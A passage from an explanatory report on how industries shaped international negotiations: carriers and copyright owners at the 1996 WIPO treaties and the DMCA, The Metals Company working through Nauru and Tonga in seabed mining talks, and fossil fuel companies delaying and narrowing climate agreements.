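Delegates could easily check the carriers' account of how networks work. In 1996 many governments still owned their national telephone company, so a delegate who doubted the description of a router could call an engineer back home. Some of those governments may also have realized that, as owners of carriers, they would be among those sued for copyright infringement.

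The copyright industries did not really dispute the engineering either. They answered that countries could write exceptions for harmless copies, thereby conceding that the general rule covered those copies. That left the narrower legal question of whether a treaty should forbid something every network does and then rely on more than a hundred legislatures to permit it again. The carriers' position also did fairly little harm to copyright owners, who could still sue the person who had put the song online. The theory that opposed experts correct each other fits this case well, since each industry had the knowledge and the motive to find the weak point in the other's draft.

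Pressure on the American delegation mattered as well as good arguments. The Times reported that civil libertarians and the computer industry had attacked the delegation's proposal, and Samuelson credited "substantial pressure" on the delegation for its retreat. The patent office had asked for public comments before the conference, and EFF's *WIPO Archive* lists replies from the Digital Future Coalition and the EFF dated 22 November, ten days before the opening. Some delegates were presumably persuaded by the argument about routers, and others by the Americans' loss of interest in their own clause.

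### Companies that only provide the network

The draft treaty had no article on the liability of internet providers, and Article 7 did not mention them. CCIA nonetheless thanked delegates for removing language from Article 7 "which would have imposed direct and contributory liability" on providers. Combined with national law, that language could have made them liable. If each temporary copy made in transmission was a reproduction, and the provider's machine made it, a court could hold the provider responsible whether or not anyone there knew about it.

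American courts had already disagreed about whether online services were liable for infringing material their users posted. In 1993 one held the operator of an electronic bulletin board liable for *Playboy* photographs that users had posted, even though the operator denied knowing about them. In 1995 another refused to treat the internet provider Netcom as a direct infringer when its system automatically copied a customer's postings, because every server that passed them on would then have been liable too. The judge left open whether Netcom was liable for failing to act after it received a complaint.

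Carriers also worried about the new right to communicate works to the public, which covers putting them online. Liedes explained in notes on the draft that what counted was the initial act of making a work available, not providing server space or connections. Because explanatory notes are not part of a treaty, the carriers wanted something that courts would have to take more seriously. They got an agreed statement that "the mere provision of physical facilities" for a communication is not itself a communication.

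This protected a telephone company that supplied wires. Its protection for a company that hosted customers' web pages was much less clear, since hosting involves more than physical facilities. A country could also still punish a provider for knowingly helping someone else infringe. The copyright industries therefore kept most of their legal claims against hosts, and the argument over those claims moved back to Washington.

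### Tools that defeat copy protection

Article 13 of WIPO's August draft would have required states to outlaw the making, importing or distributing of "protection-defeating devices" by anyone with reason to know they would be used to infringe. The definition covered any product or component whose "primary purpose or primary effect" was to get around copy protection. The stalled American bills used a similar test.

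Electronics makers disliked the word "effect" in the draft because a court might judge a machine by what it mostly did in customers' hands, regardless of what its designers had intended. In 1984 the US Supreme Court had allowed Sony to sell its Betamax video recorder because the machine had substantial lawful uses, even though some owners copied films illegally. Under the draft, a recorder that failed to respond to a studio's new copy-protection signal might count as a protection-defeating device. Libraries and scholars were worried because the same tool can unlock a work for piracy or for lawful quotation.

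The studios could fairly reply that a ban on using circumvention tools is almost useless if anyone may sell them, because nobody can watch what people do at home. That argument did not persuade the conference, and the final Article 11 is very close to a more general wording proposed by African delegations. It requires states to provide "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" against the circumvention of effective protection measures that authors use in exercising their rights. It covers only measures that restrict acts that neither the author nor the law permits.

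The final text of the article does not mention devices, so a state can comply by punishing only people who break copy protection in order to infringe, or it can ban the tools as well. Device makers had got a definition they feared removed, and the studios had obtained a duty to legislate that most countries did not have before.

### The database treaty

A third draft treaty would have protected databases, including those that contain only facts. Copyright law usually doesn't protect facts. In 1991 the US Supreme Court let one company copy names and numbers from another's telephone directory, because listing people alphabetically involves no creativity. Database publishers argued that nobody would pay to compile information if a rival could copy it the next day. The European Union gave publishers a right separate from copyright in March 1996, and the draft treaty proposed a similar right lasting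 15 or 25 years.

WIPO's *Basic Proposal for the Substantive Provisions of the Treaty on Intellectual Property* (1996) recorded that some delegations were ready to go ahead with the treaty and others wanted more study. American scientists had learned of the proposed treaty late. In October, the heads of the U.S. national academies of science, engineering and medicine warned the Secretary of Commerce in a letter that it could seriously damage research, which depends on combining other people's data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation asked the patent office to have the treaty taken off the conference agenda.

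The conference postponed the draft database treaty, according to the U.S. *Senate Executive Report 105-25*, and never returned to it. Unlike the other disputed proposals, it did not build on an older treaty, and countries had hardly any experience with such protection, so delegates had an easy reason to wait. The House of Representatives added database protection to the American copyright bill in 1998, but negotiators from the two houses removed it, according to *Federal Copyright Law* (Manz, 1999). By June 2004, according to the EFF's *Notes from the June 7-9 WIPO Meetings on the Draft Broadcasting Treaty* (2004), WIPO's copyright committee no longer discussed database protection at every meeting, and two American bills on it were stuck in committee.

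### Who was missing

No industry represented ordinary readers, listeners and viewers in Geneva. They benefited when their interests matched those of a carrier or device maker. A rule that made it unlawful to load a web page would have hurt telephone companies as well as readers, so readers had powerful allies against it. But nobody with comparable resources had a reason to defend a student who wanted to copy a few seconds of a protected film for a class presentation.

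Libraries and scholars tried to fill the gap, with far less money. Small internet providers were also at a disadvantage, because they could not afford the lawyers that a large telephone company would employ under almost any liability rule. Developing countries did have votes, and the African wording on copy protection shows that they used them. But many had very few internet users in 1996 and could not have known how the rules would affect schools or businesses that did not yet exist.

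In *Digital Copyright*, Litman finds the same weakness in how the United States makes copyright law. Congress has long asked the affected industries to negotiate with one another and then enacted the result, and an industry rarely gives up something valuable to protect people outside the negotiations. This limits how much the public benefits from competition between companies, because rivals that expose each other's false claims can also settle their differences at a third party's expense.

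### The second round in Washington

Lehman initialled the treaties in Geneva but lacked the authority to sign them. The United States signed on 12 April 1997, according to LLRX's *CongressLine* (1997). President Clinton (1997) sent them to the Senate that July and wrote that they required new legislation. The administration now had an international commitment to put in front of Congress, which it had lacked in 1995.

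The administration's bill went considerably further than the treaty required. It banned devices as well as the act of circumvention, although Article 11 left that choice to each state. A rival bill from Representatives Rick Boucher and Tom Campbell would have punished only people who circumvented protection to infringe. Its existence is good evidence that the treaty did not require the broader ban. The American Civil Liberties Union and the EFF urged the chairman of the House Commerce Committee to reject the administration's version. But supporters of the broad ban could say they were carrying out a treaty, and their opponents had to explain why a narrower law would be enough.

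The telephone companies and online services would not support the bill until Congress dealt with their liability. In early 1998 Hatch and other members of Congress supervised months of talks between these companies and the copyright industries. The resulting deal became part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Clinton signed in October.

The deal protects providers from paying damages when they carry data, keep temporary copies to speed up delivery, host customers' material or link to other sites. The conditions vary by activity. A carrier qualifies if someone else starts the transmission, the process is automatic, and the carrier neither changes the content nor keeps it longer than necessary. These conditions resemble the description of a router that delegates had heard in Geneva. A host must remove material promptly when a copyright owner complains or when the infringement is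 apparent. Providers do not have to monitor their customers to qualify, but they must have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers.

The law also addressed the issue in the 1993 repair company case. Turning on a computer to repair it no longer infringes the copyright in the software it loads. Congress did not decide whether temporary copies infringe copyright in general, because the companies most worried about that question now had their own protection.

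Device makers did less well. The act bans products that are designed mainly to defeat protection, have little other commercial use, or are marketed for that purpose. It dropped the phrase "primary effect" and does not require most products to respond to any particular copy-protection signal. Analogue video recorders are an exception, under a clause that the film studios wanted. Libraries won a review every three years in which the Librarian of Congress can allow people to circumvent protection for certain kinds of works, but cannot legalise the sale of the tools they need to do so.

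The deal between providers and copyright owners gave users a right of reply. If a studio complains about a video that lawfully quotes one of its films, the host will usually take the video down, because it could lose its protection if it refuses. The person who posted the video can object. Unless the studio sues, the host must then restore the video after 10 to 14 business days, which is too late for a campaign video posted a week before an election.

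## Mining companies' work through sponsoring states in seabed negotiations

A company that wants to mine the international seabed under the UN's rules needs a government to sponsor it, though not necessarily its own. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga, two small Pacific states that sponsor them. Both states can invoke treaty clauses that the company cannot, and they can vote on the mining rules when they hold a seat on the body that adopts them.

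The company wants to mine polymetallic nodules, lumps on the ocean floor that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. They lie mainly in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, between Hawaii and Mexico. Nobody has mined them commercially yet.

### Common heritage, contracts and sponsors

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that the seabed beyond national waters should belong to everyone. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, made it the "common heritage of mankind". No state may claim any part of it, and parties to the Convention must share the financial benefits of mining fairly, with particular regard to developing countries. The International Seabed Authority controls the mining. All parties to the Convention are members of the Authority, but the United States never joined the Convention and attends the Authority's meetings as an observer.

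A company needs a contract with the Authority to explore the seabed, and must have a separate plan approved before it can mine. A member state must sponsor the company, which must either have that state's nationality or be effectively controlled by the state or its nationals. The sponsoring state vouches for the company and must make sure it obeys its contract. In 2010 Nauru, worried that it could not pay for an accident, proposed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber, the court for such questions, what liability a sponsor faces. The Chamber answered in 2011 that a sponsor is liable only if the damage results from its own failure to supervise, and that poor states have the same duties as rich ones.

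The Convention also tries to secure mining sites for poor countries. An applicant for an ordinary nodule site must survey an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority grants the applicant one half and reserves the other for developing countries, or for the Enterprise, a mining body that the Authority is meant to run. A developing country can therefore get a surveyed site without paying for the survey. But it can also sponsor a foreign-owned company there, which is how The Metals Company's subsidiaries obtained their areas. One subsidiary, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), signed its exploration contract in 2011. Tonga sponsors another, Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML).

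### What the consortia of the 1970s wanted

Four international consortia, whose American members included Kennecott, US Steel and Lockheed, were the first companies to pursue nodules seriously. In 1978 one of them lifted several hundred tonnes of nodules from the Pacific. The consortia wanted secure, exclusive rights to a site for long enough to recover their investment. They opposed handing over technology, limits on production, and large payments before they had sold anything.

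Mining companies also wanted an alternative to the treaty. In 1971 the American Mining Congress, a trade association, drafted a bill under which the United States would issue its own licenses for seabed mining. The U.S. Congress passed a later version in 1980 as the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act.

The 1982 Convention contained nearly everything the companies had fought, and President Reagan refused to sign it. His administration objected to the compulsory transfer of private technology, the production limits and the financial burdens. These objections closely matched the companies' complaints. The administration also objected that the United States had no guaranteed seat on the Authority's Council, that amendments could bind the country without the Senate's consent, and that money might go to national liberation movements. The companies had less reason to care about these points.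 Reagan's officials also disliked the idea of an international body running mines, so they might well have rejected the text without any lobbying.

Britain and West Germany also refused to sign. By late 1993 enough states had ratified the Convention for it to take effect, but almost all were developing countries, and the Authority would have had little money without the large industrial economies. In July 1994 states therefore adopted an agreement that overrides much of the Convention's part on the seabed.

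| Subject | 1982 Convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise on fair terms if it cannot buy it elsewhere | No such duty; the Enterprise uses the open market or joint ventures |
| Production | Ceiling tied to growth in nickel consumption | No ceiling; limits on subsidies |
| Annual fixed fee | $1 million from the start of the contract | Nothing until commercial production |
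| Charges on output | Rates fixed in the treaty | To be set later, in line with mining on land |
| The Enterprise's first mine | Member states help finance it | No duty to finance it |

The 1994 agreement also guarantees the United States a Council seat if it joins, which it has not yet done. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), members elected Italy to the Council on the understanding that it would give up its seat if the United States joined.

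The consortia gained little because metal prices had fallen and most had stopped work in the 1980s. The benefit went to later companies such as NORI, which under the original terms would have owed $15 million in annual fees by July 2026 without having sold any nodules.

### Who writes the mining code

The mining code is the Authority's set of rules for exploring and mining. The exploration rules date from 2000 to 2012, but the mining rules are unfinished. The Legal and Technical Commission, whose 41 members the Council elects as experts, wrote the early drafts. The Council's 36 states are now negotiating the text, which the Council must adopt and the Assembly of all members must then approve. The Commission still drafts the detailed standards, reviews applications and checks contractors' annual reports, mostly in closed meetings.

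The Council cannot easily reject a mining plan that the Commission recommends. Under the 1994 agreement, rejection requires a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of the Council's voting groups. One group consists of the four states that have invested most in seabed mining, so two of those states could prevent the rejection of a plan that the other 34 Council members opposed. If the Council takes no decision, the plan normally counts as approved after 60 days.

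Companies can suggest wording for the code in their own names. NORI and TOML (2023) objected to a draft clause on sponsorship agreements, using the form meant for delegations. They argued that the Authority had no power to disclose these agreements, which contained commercially sensitive information. But such a proposal still needs support from states, and a company's sponsor is the obvious one to ask first. In 2019 Gerard Barron, who runs what is now The Metals Company, addressed the Council from Nauru's seat. Companies may depend less on such arrangements in future. According to the record of the 2025 Assembly, contractors can attend the 2027 session as observers in their own right, although delegates disagreed in July 2026 about whether that record was accurate.

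The Convention does not define "effective control" of a contractor, and the phrase's meaning matters a great deal to The Metals Company. Delegates have disagreed over whether it means regulatory control or economic control through ownership. Nauru's supervision of NORI, which is registered there, is enough if the test is regulatory, but if the test is ownership, NORI might also need sponsorship from Canada, which has supported a moratorium since 2023. Delegates made some progress in July 2026 by looking at who makes decisions in practice, but they have not agreed on a definition.

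Contractors also supply much of the evidence about what mining would do to the ocean floor. Under the Convention, they cannot treat data needed for environmental rules as proprietary, except for equipment designs, but they influence the evidence by deciding where and how often to take samples. In July 2026 the Commission's chair, Sissel Eriksen, said that some contractors had done excellent studies but that many needed to explain better how their work would support future impact assessments. The Deep Ocean Stewardship Initiative, a network of specialists, warned that uneven sampling could leave considerable gaps in the baseline, the record of conditions before mining against which inspectors would measure any damage.

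Contractors can reply that few others would pay for this research. McLachlan (2024), in *Proposed Text for payment of royalties on minerals collected during test mining*, put the cost of NORI's test mining campaign at $175 million to $200 million. Many contractors have spent much less on exploration than planned, and they blame the lack of mining rules. Some of the information can be compared across sources because public bodies such as Germany's geological institute also hold exploration contracts, though these bodies may have an interest in mining too.

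### Nauru's two-year deadline

Under the 1994 agreement, a state whose company intends to apply for approval of a mining plan can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. The company cannot make this request itself. Nauru's president, Lionel Aingimea, made the request for NORI in June 2021, which set a deadline of 9 July 2023.

The request obliged the Council to complete the rules, but it did not allow anyone to start mining. If the Council missed the deadline while an application was pending, it would have to "consider and provisionally approve" the plan on the basis of the Convention and any provisional rules. Some governments thought these words required approval. Others thought the Council could reject a plan after considering it, since a duty to approve would make the word "consider" pointless. Under either reading, the company would have had to submit a plan, with its environmental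 studies, for the Commission to review.

The Council missed the deadline, but this had no effect because NORI had not applied. In March 2023 the Council had declared that commercial mining should not go ahead without rules. In July it set a new target of 2025, which it also missed.

Nauru had a fair argument for its request, since contractors had spent years exploring under a treaty that promised them a route to mining, and states opposed to mining could otherwise block it forever by never finishing the rules. The request made the rules urgent for more than 160 other members, which a company could hardly have done alone. But it also seems to have helped the opposition. In 2022 Palau launched an alliance of countries for a moratorium, and 46 countries supported a moratorium or precautionary pause by July 2026.

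### What Nauru stands to earn

Nauru and NORI revised their sponsorship agreement on 29 May 2025. The Metals Company's *TMC the metals Co Inc. Commitments Disclosure* gives the main terms. NORI will pay Nauru $2, adjusted for inflation, for each tonne of nodules it recovers under a contract with the Authority. It will also pay an annual administration fee, initially capped at $500,000.

If NORI recovers 12.5 million tonnes in a year, the capacity in the company's mining plan, Nauru would receive $25 million, plus up to $500,000 for administration. That is about $2,000 for each of Nauru's roughly 12,000 people, a large sum for a country with few other sources of income.

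Nauru's payment would be about 1% of the company's forecast operating earnings. Edison Group's *The Metals Company*, research that the company pays for, reports a forecast of $254 per dry tonne before interest, tax and depreciation. That forecast may be too optimistic. According to *TMC pushes US seafloor mining hub amid widening losses* (2026), a consultant's report for three campaign groups found that the company was unlikely to make a profit soon. But because the payment is fixed, Nauru would not share in the gains if metal prices rose.

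The Authority would collect its own royalty, which McLachlan estimated at about $31,000 for the roughly 3,000 tonnes from NORI's test, or a little over $10 a tonne. At that rate, 12.5 million tonnes would bring in about $129 million. States have not agreed on the royalty or how to divide it, but an equal split among the Authority's 176 members would give each about $730,000. Nauru would get about 35 times as much from its private agreement. A sponsor therefore has a much stronger reason than other members to want mining to start.

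Some members could lose money overall. Oceans North, an environmental group, told the Council about a model in which seabed mining would cost land-based producers $1.9 billion in a peak year, far more than the Authority would earn.

The 2025 agreement also gives Nauru a stake in mining outside the Authority. A filing by The Metals Company shows that Nauru received a warrant, the right to buy 9,146,268 of the company's shares at $4.72 each. Nauru can use it only after certain conditions are met, including some related to American regulatory approvals. Each dollar of share price above $4.72 would then be worth about $9.1 million to Nauru, as much as the payment on 4.6 million tonnes of nodules. The company may also make "continuity payments", whose size it has not published. Nauru must hold NORI to the Authority's rules, yet it could profit if NORI's parent company obtains a licence that bypasses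 them.

Scoop's *Nauru, Metals Company revise deep sea mining agreement* reports that Nauru's president, David Adeang, called The Metals Company a "trusted and respectful" partner and said the arrangement could be a model for other developing states. The arrangement brings training, local investment and a company guarantee of some of NORI's obligations.

Tonga signed a similar agreement that August, also at $2 a tonne, and it drew more open criticism. Tonga Independent objected in *Seabed Mining Deal Could Leave Tonga Liable Before Earning a Dollar* that if new laws affect TOML's operations, the state must restore the company's "economic rights" or risk losing the contract. That could make it expensive for Tonga to tighten environmental rules, although the agreement makes an exception for what international law requires. Maka (2025) complained in *Tonga's Government Sells Out the Future for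 Deep-Sea Mining* that key financial terms were blacked out in the published version.

### The turn to American licensing

In March 2025, just before the last day of a Council session, delegates learned that The Metals Company would apply to mine under a 1980 American law. In April, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under that law, which had rarely been used, and the company then applied through an American subsidiary. NationofChange's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that its applications cover many of the same areas as its contracts with the Authority.

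The company had an understandable reason to look elsewhere, since the Council had missed its own deadline and many members now wanted no mining. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, said that any unilateral mining would violate international law. The United States replies that it never joined the Convention. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that non-members still have customary duties to prevent pollution and to assess environmental harm before mining. Mining machines also stir up sediment that can drift well beyond the licensed site.

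Developing countries also objected that the applications made outside the Convention overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority has reserved for the Enterprise. A company that first gained access to the seabed through sites meant for developing countries might now help to take other reserved sites from them.

In July 2025 the Council asked the Commission to examine whether contractors were complying with the Convention. All 21 contractors replied that they knew of no problems. The Commission then asked NORI and TOML further questions, including whether they had shared exploration data with anyone outside their contracts. Greenpeace told the Council that the American application drew on data from the two subsidiaries. If so, NORI's research under its contract with the Authority has helped its parent company apply to a rival regulator.

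NORI and TOML sued the Authority in June 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes the suit as the first contentious case before the Seabed Disputes Chamber. Contractors can bring such cases without their sponsors, but a sponsoring state has a right to take part, and Nauru used that right to support NORI. The Chamber's order, ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), records that the Authority asked the Chamber to withdraw Nauru's invitation for this stage of the case. The Chamber refused and gave Nauru 30 minutes to speak. Nauru's speaker was Aingimea, now vice-president, who had requested the two-year deadline in 2021.

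NORI argued that the Authority had accused it of possible violations without explaining the grounds or the procedure. On 18 July the Chamber unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions so that NORI could answer them. The Chamber did not grant NORI's request to suspend the inquiry or decide whether NORI had broken any rule. The company welcomed the order as protecting its rights, and the Authority said it would continue to carry out its mandate.

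Later that month the Council extended NORI's exploration contract for five years. Several European governments stressed that the extension did not affect the inquiry. Greenpeace had warned that a lack of consequences would look like permission to mine unilaterally. But refusing an extension before NORI could answer the questions would have given the company a stronger case in court.

### The position at the end of 2026

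The Council ended its July session without adopting the mining code. Its members still disagree about environmental harm, the sharing of benefits and compensation for mining countries on land. China argues that finishing the rules is the best response to unilateral mining, while the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, an alliance of environmental groups, calls the draft unfit for adoption and wants a moratorium. The moratorium's supporters are still a minority of the Authority's members, but they have little need to win a vote while the code is unfinished.

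The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which is responsible for the permits, found in March 2026 that the company's application substantially complied with its requirements. It later certified the exploration part. Conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September because the agency had not released the relevant documents to the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company said on 9 November that it expected a decision on both the exploration licence and the mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

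The Authority's inquiry will probably continue well into 2027, because the Council gave the Commission until the end of next year's second session to send the contractors the information they requested. By then Nauru and Tonga will both have seats on the Council, which receives the Commission's findings. The Authority's members elected them in July for terms that begin on 1 January 2027.

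## Fossil fuel companies' efforts to delay and narrow climate agreements

Since the late 1980s, many oil, gas and coal companies have tried to delay climate agreements or keep them vague. They have disputed the science, helped friendly states slow the talks, lobbied against ratification at home and promoted technologies that would let fossil fuel use continue. Delay benefits these companies because they already sell their products and can operate as usual until emissions are limited, whereas a seabed mining company loses money while states argue over the rules because it cannot start work.

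The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, signed in 1992, set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits only for industrialised countries, and under the Paris Agreement of 2015 every country chooses its own target. The parties meet each year at a conference called a COP. COP31 took place in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026.

### The Global Climate Coalition

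The Global Climate Coalition, an American business group, was the largest early opponent of binding limits. Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, reconstructs its history from tax records, congressional testimony, internal papers and interviews. The National Association of Manufacturers founded it in June 1989, after the Montreal Protocol had imposed compulsory cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. The coalition's members wanted to avoid similar cuts in carbon dioxide. At its peak in 1991 it had 79 member organisations. Electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries made up almost half of the membership on average. Oil and gas organisations made up about 15%, but one of them, the American Petroleum Institute, represented all the major oil companies.

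A DuPont representative testified to Congress for the coalition in July 1989. DuPont had backed limits on CFCs, for which it could sell substitutes, but it also owned an oil company, Conoco.

The coalition argued that the science was uncertain, that cuts would damage the economy, and that developing countries should have to make cuts too. Many people with no stake in coal shared the last concern, but Brulle writes that the coalition pressed it at the 1992 Rio conference because developing countries would refuse, which would rule out binding cuts for anyone. The convention that states signed in Rio contained no binding cuts, as the American government had demanded, and the coalition then urged the Senate to approve it.

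The argument about science failed first. In December 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, found "a discernible human influence" on the climate. That same month, the coalition's own scientists told it in an internal draft that almost all the sceptics' arguments were wrong. The coalition still joined a public attack on Benjamin Santer, the lead author of the relevant chapter, whom critics accused of removing references to uncertainty. The panel's chairman answered the charges, the parties endorsed the report in July 1996, and BP left the coalition that October. Governments had their own climate scientists, so they did not depend on the companies for this information.

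The companies had a stronger position on costs, which governments found harder to check. One study for the coalition estimated that the Kyoto Protocol would cost a family of four $2,700. A press report on another study put the national cost at up to $120 billion, while the White House expected $7 billion to $12 billion. Paul Bernstein, an economist who worked on several of the coalition's studies, later said that the studies, by design, did not fully examine the cost of failing to act.

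### Kyoto and the US Senate

In 1996 the Clinton administration began to support binding limits, and the coalition turned to the Senate. William O'Keefe, its head, later said the coalition had met members of Congress every week. The coalition also helped Senators Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel gather support for a resolution opposing any climate agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Senate passed the resolution 95–0 in July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference.

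The coalition and its allies then launched a $13 million advertising campaign with the slogan "It's not global and it won't work". The campaign cost more than the coalition itself reported spending between 1994 and 2001. Its lobbyists also went to Kyoto, where they failed to stop delegates from agreeing that industrialised countries would cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels and that developing countries would have no targets. The Senate had said it would reject such an agreement.

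In 1998 the coalition tried to raise money for another campaign, but most members saw no need for one. A former official told Brulle that they thought the Senate resolution and the Republican majority were enough to stop ratification. President Clinton never submitted the protocol to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in March 2001. Like the Paris Agreement, the protocol could take effect only after ratifying countries met an emissions threshold. Without the United States, the other industrialised countries needed Russia's ratification to meet it, and the protocol did not take effect until 2005.

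The most direct evidence of the coalition's influence is a set of talking points that State Department officials prepared for a June 2001 meeting with it. ClimateFiles' *2001 State Department Briefing for Global Climate Coalition Meeting* quotes them: "POTUS rejected Kyoto, in part, based on input from you." But officials do write such lines to please their guests. The Senate vote is also weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason as the unanimous votes on the telecommunication treaty. Byrd came from West Virginia, a coal state, and few senators of either party wanted to exempt China. The coalition probably strengthened and organised an objection that most of the Senate already held.

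### Donald Pearlman and the oil exporters

Donald Pearlman, a Washington lawyer and former Reagan administration official, ran a smaller group called the Climate Council. Greenpeace's *Don Pearlman, Climate Council Meeting (7/9/01)* (2001) describes the council's backers as well hidden but lists coal companies, railroads and utilities among its early funders. Greenpeace was a determined opponent, but American officials gave a similar account. In ClimateFiles' *2001 State Department Briefing for Don Pearlman, Climate Council Meeting*, they wrote that the council "prefers to keep a low profile" and represented "coal and other industry members", and they described Pearlman as an adviser to "the Saudi and other participants" in the negotiations.

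Chemnick (2018) reports in *Oil kingdom and a 'high priest' stall action for 30 years* that Pearlman attended the IPCC's August 1990 meeting in Sundsvall, Sweden, and almost every one after it until he died in 2005. He understood early that the Saudi delegation would defend fossil fuels more reliably than the American government, which changed with each election. Through him, an American coal company could advise a delegation that had a vote.

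The Global Climate Coalition also worked with oil exporters. *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (De Pryck, Viola and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, reports that the coalition gave members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, strategic information and political support, and was caught passing them text.

The effect of this help is harder to judge. Saudi Arabia owns its national oil company, Aramco, and several of its negotiators had close ties to the company, so it would have opposed limits on oil even without an American lawyer. Pearlman could presumably offer drafting skill and a long memory of earlier sessions, but the Saudi delegation did not need him to keep opposing them. At COP29 in 2024, almost two decades after his death, a Saudi representative said the Arab Group would accept no text that targeted fossil fuels, according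 to Rathi, Dlouhy and Ainger (2024).

### Why obstruction costs so little

The parties to the climate convention never adopted a voting rule, so they decide important questions by consensus, which normally means that no party formally objects. A company that opposes a strong text therefore needs only one determined government on its side, even when almost all the others support the text. De Pryck and colleagues mention a proposal to let a seven-eighths majority decide. If 200 parties voted, a text would need 175 votes to pass, so its opponents would need 26 to block it. But the parties would probably have to adopt that rule by consensus too.

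A chair can sometimes declare a consensus over an objection, as the Mexican chair did at COP16 in Cancún in 2010, when only Bolivia objected. Overruling Saudi Arabia or the United States would be riskier, so in practice mainly large states and their allies can block a decision. Scientific American's *U.S. Stands with Russia and Saudi Arabia against Climate Science* reports that four countries (the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait) stopped COP24 in 2018 from "welcoming" a scientific report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming.

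A delegation can also delay the talks without blocking a decision. By custom, chairs cannot refuse to let a party speak, and the Saudi delegation has repeatedly used this to raise points of order and reopen its objections under different agenda items. It has also made the talks on helping poor countries adapt to climate change depend on progress in the talks on "response measures", which cover what oil exporters and others might lose when the world cuts emissions. Poor countries need the help, so they have a reason to give way. Their delegations are also often small, and cannot cover several meetings at once or keep experts negotiating all night.

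### What reached the text

Article 4.10 of the 1992 convention is the best example of a particular clause that can be linked to lobbying. It requires parties to take account of countries whose economies depend heavily on producing or using fossil fuels and which would have serious difficulty switching to alternatives. De Pryck and colleagues cite research finding that Australia and an industry group, the International Climate Change Partnership, were crucial in drafting it. The clause gave exporters a treaty basis for the later talks on response measures. Australia is a large coal exporter and might have wanted such a clause anyway, so the research cannot show that the convention would have lacked one without the group.

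Some climate agreements do not mention fossil fuels. During the Kyoto talks, OPEC members opposed any mention of energy or oil taxes. Before the Paris Agreement, Saudi Arabia and other exporters resisted any long-term goal that used the word "carbon", as in "decarbonisation" or "carbon neutrality". The Paris goal refers instead to a balance between emissions and removals of greenhouse gases.

Since then, the argument has often been about technology. Carbon capture and storage removes carbon dioxide from a power station's chimney and buries it, which would let the station keep burning coal or gas. COP26 in 2021 called for a "phasedown of unabated coal power". "Unabated" roughly means without such equipment, but the decision did not say how much carbon dioxide a plant must capture. A coal plant that would otherwise emit 5 million tonnes a year would still release 500,000 tonnes if it captured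 90% and 2.5 million if it captured half, and its owner could claim that the coal was abated in either case.

De Pryck and colleagues count seven occasions on which Saudi Arabia tried to add "unabated" to sentences in the IPCC's latest assessment. Oil companies, too, promote carbon capture, along with natural gas and methods of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Carbon capture has reasonable uses, for instance in cement works, whose emissions come partly from the limestone itself. Negotiators should not dismiss it because companies favor it, but they should ask for evidence that it works cheaply on the scale its sellers promise. Some weak phrases did not come from companies. At COP26, India and China, which both burn a great deal of coal, objected to a "phaseout" of it.

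### Counting fossil fuel delegates

Campaign groups have counted fossil fuel representatives at the conferences since 2021. They use the affiliations that people gave in the UN's list of participants to identify those who work for fossil fuel companies or for organisations that represent them. De Pryck and colleagues give the figures for COP26 to COP28.

| Conference | Count | Basis |
|---|---|---|
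| COP26, Glasgow, 2021 | 503 | Individual lobbyists |
| COP27, Sharm el-Sheikh, 2022 | 636 | Individual lobbyists |
| COP28, Dubai, 2023 | 2,456 | Individual lobbyists |
| COP29, Baku, 2024 | 1,773 | Individual lobbyists |
| COP30, Belém, 2025 | About 1,600 | Individual lobbyists |
| COP31, Antalya, 2026 | About 500 people from 103 groups | Groups with poor records on climate policy, in several industries |

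Lobbying did not necessarily quadruple between 2022 and 2023. The Dubai conference was far larger than earlier ones, its host exports oil, and the new rule on disclosing affiliations made lobbyists easier to find. Lobbyists counted at COP30 made up one in 25 participants, according to Enternasyonal Dayanışma's *COP31 fosil yakıt şirketleriyle dolu!* (2026).

The apparent fall in 2026 comes from a change of method. Kick Big Polluters Out, the coalition of campaign groups behind the recent counts, included only companies and associations that the think tank InfluenceMap rates as obstructing climate policy or badly out of line with it (*Big Polluters at the COP31 climate talks*, 2026). Only 60 of these were fossil fuel groups, and the rest included banks, food companies and Amazon. Of their delegates, 222 had "party overflow" badges, which governments give to guests outside their official teams,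 and 203 came through non-governmental organisations. Another 45 were guests of Türkiye and 31 sat on official negotiating teams. If nobody appears twice, that makes 501 people, or about one in 180 of the more than 92,000 registrants reported in Carbon Brief's *Which countries have sent the most delegates to COP31?* (2026).

Kick Big Polluters Out also said that these groups outnumbered the delegation of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines by 100 to 1. That ratio compares 103 organisations with one very small country, and it reflects the cost of sending people to Antalya more than it reflects who influenced the text.

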